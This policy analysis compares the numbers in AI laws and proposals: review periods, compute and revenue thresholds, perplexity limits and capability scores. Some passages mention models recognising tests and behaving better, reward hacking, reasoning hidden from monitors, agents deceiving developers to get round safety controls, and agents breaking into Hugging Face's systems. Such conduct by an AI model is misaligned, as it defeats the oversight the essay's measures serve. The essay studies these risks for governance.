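On this comparison, 14 days is enough for routine tests and an early warning, while 90 days would allow a broad investigation and some time to act on the findings. Researchers could keep using the previous model during either wait, so the company would lose only the new model's advantage over it. Neither wait would by itself stop the company from selling the new model to customers.

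Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps to the 14 days, and that the company decides which work counts as exempt safety research. A law could solve the first problem by giving evaluators access to the company's computing records. It would still have to define safety research, as a law setting a spending floor would.

If a government agency has to test a model before release, the law must also specify what happens when the agency runs late. One option is to let the developer release the model once the deadline passes. This protects companies from a slow or understaffed agency, but it rewards a developer for supplying data late and puts pressure on the agency to clear a model it hasn't finished testing. A shorter review period increases that pressure, and American officials have already cut a proposed one from 90 days to 30. The other option is to make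 the developer wait for a decision, but then an agency with too few testers could hold up a harmless model for months.

American drug law uses both arrangements. A company can start testing a drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects, but it needs the agency's approval to sell the drug. The stricter rule for sales makes sense because a drug on the market can reach far more people than a trial does, and they are not watched as closely. An AI law could similarly let a developer start a limited release once the regulator's deadline passed, but require the regulator's decision before general release.

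Deadlines can affect the quality of a review even when missing them has no automatic consequence. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before an FDA deadline were more likely to be later withdrawn for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the pattern is real, reviewers under time pressure may have settled doubts in the drug's favour. An AI law could reduce that pressure by pausing the review period while the agency waits for information it has requested.

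### Why drug regulators can name a number

Drug regulators have long set numbers for how much safety testing is enough. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together regulators and drug companies from several regions, adopted its guideline E1 in 1994. The guideline covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. Under it, a company should normally test such a drug on about 1,500 people in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year.

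Most side effects appear within the first few months, so treating a few hundred patients for six months should reveal the common ones and how their frequency changes. Some patients must continue for a year because a few side effects take longer to develop or become more common with time.

The size of each group determines how rare a side effect the trial can rule out. Suppose a side effect strikes each patient independently with probability *p*. The chance that none of *n* patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer for small values of *p* is

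*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Patients with no cases | Length of treatment | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Any, including short treatment | 1 in 500 |
| 600 | Six months | 1 in 200 |
| 300 | Six months | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | One year | 3 in 100 |

The guideline uses the last of these results, that 100 patients with no serious side effect in a year give reasonable assurance that the true rate is no higher than 3%. The total of 1,500 is also partly a matter of custom. When the regulators agreed on it, Japan was accepting as few as 500 patients for some drugs because it relied more on monitoring after a drug went on sale.

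Even a trial of 1,500 patients will miss many rare harms. If a side effect strikes one person in 1,000, there is a 22% chance that nobody in the trial will have it. If it strikes one in 10,000, the chance is 86%, and a company would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Regulators accept this limit and keep watching for rare effects after approval.

AI testers cannot yet justify a figure in the same way. The rule of three works when the people in the trial resemble the people who will take the drug. But a model's most dangerous users differ from an average sample because they deliberately search for requests that get past its safeguards. Testers who get a thousand harmless answers to ordinary questions therefore learn little about whether an attacker could get a harmful one after a week of trying.

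Repeated tests of a model are not independent. Running the same task 10,000 times shows how reliably the model does that task, but very little about how it does a different one. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. The result also depends on the elicitation budget, which includes how many tokens the model can use during the test. Doctors test a drug at the dose patients will take, but nobody can fix in advance how many tokens a future user will use.

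Even if 3,000 trials of a model produced no harmful action, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At a billion requests a day, that would mean up to a million harmful actions daily.

The drug method would suit some narrower questions. A developer that wanted to know how often its agents try to get round their restrictions during ordinary work could draw 30,000 tasks at random from the agents' records and have people examine them. If they found no attempts, the true rate would probably be below one in 10,000, provided that the examiners could recognise an attempt and the agents' work did not change. A law could require a sample of that size today, but it would also have to require a new sample whenever the developer changed the model or gave it a new kind of work.

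## Does training compute still pick out the models that matter?

Training compute no longer reliably identifies the most capable AI models. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the level at which the American state laws begin to apply. The European threshold is lower and may soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier. OpenAI has proposed measuring how well a model predicts text instead of how much compute was used to train it, while others prefer to test a model's abilities or to regulate developers by size.

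### Where the two numbers came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, to report how they protected its weights, and to share their red-teaming results. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 two months later. The European Commission said then that this would cover the most advanced models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

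In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) pointed out that no model in use by mid-2024 had reached the American threshold and that the European one would affect only a handful. The Americans had set their threshold above every existing model to cover the next generation, while the Europeans had set theirs to include the current leaders. These different aims explain much of the gap between the two thresholds, but not the exact figures. Hooker observed that neither policy explained why its number was better than a larger or smaller one.

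### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler defended compute that year as the best available first filter. They relied on scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers use more compute. Models that make fewer of these errors tend to be more capable. They argued that compute is hard to cheat on because using less of it with the same training method produces a weaker and therefore less dangerous model.

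They knew that better methods would weaken this link, but thought this might happen gradually. They also cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run could add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They thought "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the training method, would be a better measure of risk, but it is much harder to calculate.

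Hooker thought the link between compute and risk was already too unstable to support a fixed number. In one of her examples, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Falcon also used more training compute, which is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, which gives roughly 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon, or about five times as many.

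Both models were well below 10^25, so this example says little about the models the laws were aimed at. But something similar happened nearer the frontier. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, and evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Hooker also warned that the policies did not specify how to count operations. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it in-house, and uses its answers to train a smaller model with 3 × 10^25. If only the smaller model's own training counts, the smaller model falls below the American threshold even though it learned from a model above it. The preamble to the EU AI Act addresses this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. But no training total includes the compute a finished model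 uses to work on a problem, and a model that works longer can often do more.

She proposed a threshold that would move each year to a set percentile of newly released models, combined with an index of several risk measures. A moving threshold would not go out of date the way a fixed one does. But a developer could not be sure before training whether the law would apply, and the law would always cover the top few percent of models, even in a year when none of them was dangerous.

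### Too many models

Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 operations. They used past growth to project how much computing power would be available for AI, and estimated how much of it developers would use for training. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the historical pattern in which a few very large runs use a big share and many smaller ones use the rest. The ranges come from repeating the calculation with different assumptions.

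The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster each year, because a training run of a given size keeps getting cheaper and more companies can afford it. By contrast, Kumar and Manning expected a relative threshold, covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, to catch about 14 to 16 new models a year.

Their forecast could be too high if some companies keep large models out of Europe to avoid the rules, or if the Act does not cover image and video generators. It could be too low if modified versions of a model count separately. The research group Epoch AI also projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed such thresholds by 2030, and thinks its counts are probably low because developers are less likely to document smaller models publicly.

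Covering too many models is burdensome but manageable. If one official needed a month to review each model, reviewing 200 models would take about 17 officials a year. Much of the burden would fall on developers whose models were no more capable than older, widely available ones. Those developers could reasonably complain, and a short-staffed regulator might spend its time on their paperwork rather than on the few models that deserved a close look.

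### Too few models

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published internal measurements of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with under 10^26 operations, many with far less. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it made no effort to slow its research.

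In March 2025 the academic Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison (2025), said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger.

According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the new figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving out later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov noted in a comment on the post that "most" still means the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 10^26. Anthropic did not publish a total for each model.

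Nesov's point matters for the state laws that set their threshold at 10^26, because a single Claude model above that threshold would bring Anthropic under them. But the laws require a report at release only for frontier models, so a Claude model below the threshold would not need one, however capable it was. A rival that kept every model below 10^26 would have no obligations under them.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. The company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving,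 although a company of Anthropic's size can afford compliance more easily than a newcomer.

Lowering the threshold would help only for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *g* every year, a model that first took *C* operations will take

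*C* / *g*^*t*

after *t* years. With *C* = 10^26, *g* = 6 and *t* = 2, the answer is 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until it falls to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |

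At the sixfold rate, cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets only about 15 months of progress. The cost of matching an older model would fall just as quickly. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. Two years later, a developer could match the result for about $4 million.

This calculation assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate, that the gains are as large for dangerous abilities as for the ones benchmarks measure, and that the methods work as well in small training runs as in large ones. It also assumes that every developer has the best methods, although the leading companies keep theirs secret. A start-up might therefore need three or four years to do what the table shows in two.

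A fixed compute threshold will not work for long. Whether it should fall as models need less compute to reach a given ability depends on what lawmakers are worried about. If they want to watch the newest and least understood models, the threshold can leave out a model that only matches the leaders of two years ago, and it could even rise. If they are worried about a specific ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the threshold would have to keep falling unless society had built adequate defences, because the ability remains just as dangerous when better models exist.

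### Measuring how well a model predicts text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that takes better algorithms into account. During pretraining, the main training run, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Developers test it on text they have held back. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and its pretraining loss is the average across all tokens in the test. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of that average. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

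In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on the company's own code. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the correct token was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for this later model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

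He suggests that developers agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. An example would be a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it has stayed informative for years, unlike most benchmarks.

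Kaplan values loss as a research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. His main evidence is a comparison between loss and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
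| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss doesn't measure that gain. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, and his proposal allows for other measurements, so Kaplan's figures show that a limit based on loss alone would fail but don't refute the whole proposal.

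The table also shows why a law could not simply set a loss limit of, say, 0.7. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses come from different tests, so these numbers don't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted text better than o3. Losses may not be comparable even within one company. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, notes a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

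Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test. Developers under a limit would have no reason to secretly train on the test, because that would make their models look better and bring them closer to the limit.

Developers would have a reason to make their models look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. It would assign Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but Kaplan describes subtler ones, according to 机器之心. A developer could change how quickly the model's learning slows at the end of pretraining, or add a second training goal besides predicting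 the next token. Either could raise the measured loss without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing.

Auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly retrain a model to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Honest changes would still cause disputes. For example, if a company switched to predicting several tokens at once because that worked better, its model's score might worsen, and the auditor would have to decide whether the switch was evasion.

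Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to pursue a high score by the wrong means. In the company's automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, scores fell as model size rose, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

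Four models are weak evidence, and Kaplan treats the result as preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the audit. Stronger pretraining also creates a danger, because it lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that while a limit was in force, researchers would keep finding better training methods that their companies could not fully use. If someone stole those methods, or the limit ended, capabilities could jump. The group still supports a limit on perplexity as a first step, because it would gain time and regulators could close loopholes as they found them. The group would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well.

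### Testing what a model can do

A law could also apply once a model's measured ability passes a set level. This would cover o3 before GPT-4.5 and would count improvements from any stage of training. But single benchmarks become outdated too quickly to set that level. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating, and the test can no longer separate the best models.

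The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale, using a method from educational testing called item response theory, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In the version Ho and colleagues developed, a model of ability *C* taking a benchmark of difficulty *D* has an expected score of

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Not every model has to take every test. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results connect the two, and the scale can continue after the old benchmark has worn out.

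A regulator could not adopt Anthropic's scores as they stand. They rely mostly on internal benchmarks and are not directly comparable with Epoch's public scores, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which tends to favour Claude. A legal threshold of 150 would be meaningful only if one body chose the benchmarks and ran them the same way for every developer.

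Kaplan argues that capability scores are harder to fake than loss, because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. But a developer can also test with a small token budget, which can miss much of what a model can do, as the UK AI Security Institute's experiments showed. It could also train a model to refuse certain tasks in a way that customers with the right permissions could turn off.

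Capability scores also come late, because a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, and the developer's own researchers may start using the model at once. Heim and Koessler preferred compute as the first filter largely for this reason. A regulator who used only capability scores would have little warning of a dangerous model. Compute is known earlier, but a regulator who relied on it alone would be warned about the wrong models.

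An average score can also hide the ability that matters most. A model that was mediocre at law, medicine and history but exceptional at breaking into computers might have an ordinary average score. Kaplan therefore proposes adding direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

### Regulating the company

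Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should cover large AI developers as companies instead of deciding model by model. It could apply to companies based on their yearly spending on AI research and development. Some risks don't come from any one finished model. For example, a spy could steal a company's training methods, or the company could use an unreleased model on its own systems without enough supervision.

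Kaplan's disclosure strengthens this argument. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore spend billions of dollars on computing while training each of its models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Almost any test of company size would cover Alder, the imaginary developer that spends $5 billion a year on AI but has no model above the American threshold.

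The American state laws and the FRONTIER Act apply the compute test before their financial tests, which made sense when lawmakers could expect every leading model to exceed 10^26. Now this sequence means a company's size may never be considered.

A developer could try to get below a spending trigger by dividing its work among several companies, but a law can prevent this by counting affiliates' spending together, as the FRONTIER Act does. It would be harder for a law to address a developer that hires an independent firm to do its training. A developer could also lower its total by assigning the cost of chips to serving customers, but this would only get it below the trigger if it were already close. With a $1 billion trigger, a developer spending $5 billion would have to hide four-fifths of its budget, which would be harder than adjusting one model's loss.

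The larger weakness is that a small company can build a dangerous model. If matching a $140 million training run costs $4 million two years later, a developer with 20 employees could do it and remain far below any plausible spending trigger. The large developers would have had those two years to study models of that strength and warn others about them. This helps if the small company sells access and can block harmful requests, but less if it publishes the weights, since anyone could then remove the safeguards.

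Lawmakers could cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year, uses more than 10^26 operations on a model, or releases one that scores above a set level on an independent test. The law would cover Alder because of its spending. It would cover the 20-person company because of its test result, but only if somebody tested its model. To evade the law, a developer would have to stay below all three thresholds.

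## How do the numbers change between first draft and law?

American lawmakers have usually made the numbers in AI bills easier to meet as the bills advanced. California and New York dropped mandatory audits and gave smaller developers lighter duties, and the White House cut a planned 90-day review of new models to 30 days. But in Congress, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act shortened a reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and extended their bill to start-ups with no revenue.

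### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers to test their largest models for dangerous abilities and to be able to shut them down. The first version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with similar performance, regardless of cost. By August the bill covered only models whose training compute had also cost more than $100 million, along with versions fine-tuned at a cost of at least $10 million.

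Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, reports that Wiener made further changes that month in response to industry criticism. He made lying to the state about safety a civil offence instead of a crime and dropped a proposed regulatory agency, although the bill kept a smaller oversight board. Anthropic had objected that the state's attorney general could sue a developer for negligence before any disaster happened. After the changes, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill.

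Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Eight members of Congress had urged him to do so because of the burden on companies, but one of his stated objections was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. By that reasoning, the $100 million threshold had made the bill worse. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and convened a group of experts to recommend some.

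As it stood on July 8, 2025, Wiener's second bill, SB 53, applied every duty to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Eight days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed limiting the bill to developers with at least $100 million in annual revenue, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to its analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The analysis does not attribute the figure to any particular company. It lists two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it.

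Wiener later raised the figure to $500 million in response to opponents. But the final law created a lower tier for developers below that figure, so the effect of the increase depends on a company's size. The table compares three developers that have all trained a model above the compute threshold.

| Annual revenue | July 8 text | With the committee's $100 million test | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
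| $50 million | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| $800 million | All duties | All duties | All duties |

The committee's version would have exempted the smallest developer from the law entirely, but the final text covers it again. The mid-sized developer gained most from the change to $500 million because it no longer has to write a safety framework.

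The committee also added a 24-hour deadline for developers to report an incident that posed an imminent threat, and a yearly outside audit starting in 2030. The late start was meant to give the new business of AI auditing time to grow. The version that went to the final vote kept the 24-hour deadline but not the audits. California passed separate auditing laws a year later.

Another change weakened the 15-day reporting deadline without altering the number. The July text counted the theft of a model's weights as an incident in itself, while the final law generally counts a theft only if someone is hurt. This change probably matters more than adding a few days to the deadline would have.

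The legislature also broadened the definition of a catastrophic risk. The July text covered risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the final law lowered that threshold to more than 50. Developers therefore have to plan for somewhat smaller disasters, but the change may have little practical effect because a model capable of killing 60 people could probably also kill 110.

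### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it later, a common arrangement in New York known as a chapter amendment. The amended law closely resembles California's.

The earlier text covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million worth of compute. The final version drops the cost test and reserves the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This helps laboratories that spend heavily but have little revenue, and it could eventually make the law stricter for rich companies. If the price of renting a chip fell from $2 to $1.40 an hour, the cost of 10^26 operations would drop from about $140 million to $97 million. A model of that size would have fallen outside the earlier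 text, but the final version would still cover its developer if the company's revenue exceeded $500 million.

The earlier text also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, with a threshold of $5 million in compute. CSIS thinks legislators wrote this provision in response to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025, and dropped it because developers might build small, dangerous models by other methods. That concern is a reason to write a broader rule, since dropping the provision left out cheap distilled models as well as small models built by other methods.

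According to news reports at the time, the June text set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The final limits are $1 million and $3 million. A company with $8 billion in annual revenue earns $30 million in about a day and a half, and $3 million in a little over three hours.

Legislators also removed whistleblower protections, a ban on releasing models that posed too high a risk, and compulsory outside evaluation, which CSIS says had met fierce opposition. Here too, a few provisions became stricter. The threshold for catastrophic harm fell from 100 people to 50, and the final amendment added the risk that a developer loses control of its model.

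CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", meaning that once California had a law the industry could accept, other states moved quickly towards it. If so, the concessions Wiener made in California also shaped New York's law, and companies did not have to win each of them again.

### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then began to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. Officials drafted an executive order that would give the government access to them 90 days in advance, and planned a signing ceremony for May 21.

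President Trump cancelled it. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, AI companies and David Sacks had warned that 90 days would be too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. Sacks had left his post as White House AI chief in March but still advised the president. Industry leaders reportedly wanted 14 days, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. Trump said publicly that he disliked parts of the order and mentioned competition from China.

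LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* summarises a Politico report that described three camps within the administration. Sacks wanted as little regulation as possible, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might use the models as weapons. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government an early look.

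Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all advised on the first version of the order. According to WIRED, executives at several of the largest firms told officials that the White House could not put off an order forever, because models were getting more powerful. Wiles, Bessent and other officials met on June 1, with Sacks on the phone. Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept 30 days, approved the order that night and signed it in private on June 2. Anthropic praised it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said it got the balance right.

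Reports differ on whether the 90-day review would have been compulsory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes it as mandatory, with formal powers for the government to evaluate models, and WIRED reports that the draft "would have required" access. LaCasse describes the draft as voluntary, and Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls it "nearly identical" to the signed order. WIRED also reports that officials made few substantive changes apart from the number of days, which is hard to reconcile with a switch from compulsory to voluntary review. The draft was therefore probably voluntary, and the main concession was the 60 days.

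Much of the press also misdescribed the 30 days. Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a developer can give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before its release to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, not before its public release. If a developer gave its partners a model on June 1 and released it to the public on July 15, the government could have had it since May 2, 74 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered five would still be within the framework.

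The order also rules out using this framework to create a compulsory licence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities, so outsiders may not know what the threshold is.

Thirty days leaves enough time for some useful testing. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, for most evaluations. Fourteen days would have allowed only half that time. But The Next Web points out that the length matters less when a company can decline to take part. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the testing plan but criticised Trump for having scrapped similar measures in President Biden's order.

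### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026 and asked for comments. Seven weeks later, they introduced its rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

The draft drew complaints from several groups, most of which objected to its three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Tech Times reports that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, called its position a "hard no", and that a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for talks. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Google and Microsoft among others, supported the draft.

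The sponsors then tightened several numbers:

- A frontier developer would have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident.
- Developers would no longer need more than $50 million in revenue to have basic duties. Birch, the imaginary start-up with no sales, would have escaped the June draft completely.
- The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop using a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobedience.

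The July bill also widened the definition of an incident. As the Future of Privacy Forum noted, the June draft did not include cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The July bill includes them if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the sponsors' summary of the July bill from Lori Trahan's office, does not credit any company or group with a particular change. Events may have mattered more than lobbying. The bill appeared within days of the first public accounts of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's computers, and the sponsors also needed support from Democrats who had rejected the draft.

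The audit requirements, by contrast, became weaker, though less so than a move from "twice a year to yearly" suggests. The June draft would have required every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed verifier, who would check every six months whether the developer was following its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. The July bill keeps this requirement only for very large developers and requires just a yearly compliance audit for the other large ones.

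The difference matters most to companies just below the top tier. Suppose a developer above the compute threshold earns $800 million a year and spends $2 billion a year on AI. Under the June draft, a verifier would have judged its precautions twice a year. Its revenue over 36 months is $2.4 billion and its spending is $6 billion, below the $5 billion and $10 billion that define the top tier. Under the July bill, it would get one audit a year, and the auditor would not have to judge the quality of its precautions.

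The July bill also cut the money proposed for the regulator. The June draft authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that would have run the system, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Lori Trahan's office. The center now gets about $15 million. The July bill gives the work to a new under secretary and authorises no comparable sum. An agency without staff would struggle to read incident reports, whether they arrived in 72 hours or 15 days.

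The sponsors also changed how officials could update the thresholds. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, describes a power in the June draft to update key definitions. Under the July text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the under secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. Developers can now build leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the under secretary needs a power to lower the compute threshold instead.

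### The case against the numbers

The main arguments companies and their allies have made against particular numbers are that they cost too much, cause delay, and help China.

The cost argument is usually about small companies. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in 2024 that SB 1047 would harm smaller developers already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. Wiener replied that only the biggest AI companies would have to adopt safety measures. The arithmetic mostly supports him. If complying cost $5 million a year, a developer that had just spent $140 million on a single training run would be adding less than 4% to that bill, though the same amount would be 5% of revenue for a company with $100 million in sales. Li's worry makes more sense for small companies that build on models released by large ones, since a large developer afraid of liability might stop releasing them.

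OpenAI argued that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California and that Congress should regulate AI instead. Wiener called the first point a "tired argument", because the bill would have applied to any company selling to Californians, wherever it was based. He also doubted that Congress would pass anything substantial soon, and two years later there is still no federal law on frontier models. The worry about conflicting state laws is more reasonable, but New York and Illinois have since copied most of California's numbers.

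Delay was the main objection to the 90-day review. The Next Web reports that companies also feared a precedent for government control over what they could release, and argued that Chinese firms faced no similar requirement. A review would shorten an American developer's lead in the market but hardly change its lead in the laboratory. If a Chinese rival were six months behind and every American model reached customers 90 days late, the market lead would shrink to about three months. With a 30-day review, it would be five months. The developer could work on its next model during the review, so the delay would not build up from one release to the next.

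A review could still cost a company a lot of money, because three months of lost sales matter when a model may be out of date within a year. This is a good reason to keep reviews short and hire enough testers, but it doesn't show that 14 days is enough to find the problems.

### Does bargaining only weaken a number?

The table compares earlier and later versions of all the measures. "Neutral" means that a change strengthened a measure in some ways and weakened it in others, or that lawmakers later undid the change.

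| Measure | Earlier text | Later text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: models covered | Above 10^26, or similar performance | Above 10^26 and $100 million of compute | Looser |
| SB 53: revenue test for full duties | None | $100 million, then $500 million | Looser |
| SB 53: urgent incidents | 15 days | 24 hours | Tighter |
| SB 53: theft of weights | Always an incident | An incident if somebody is hurt | Looser |
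| SB 53: yearly outside audit | None, then from 2030 | None | Neutral |
| SB 53 and RAISE: catastrophic harm | 100 people | 50 people | Tighter |
| RAISE: size test | $100 million of compute | $500 million of revenue for full duties | Looser |
| RAISE: distilled models | Covered above $5 million of compute | No special rule | Looser |
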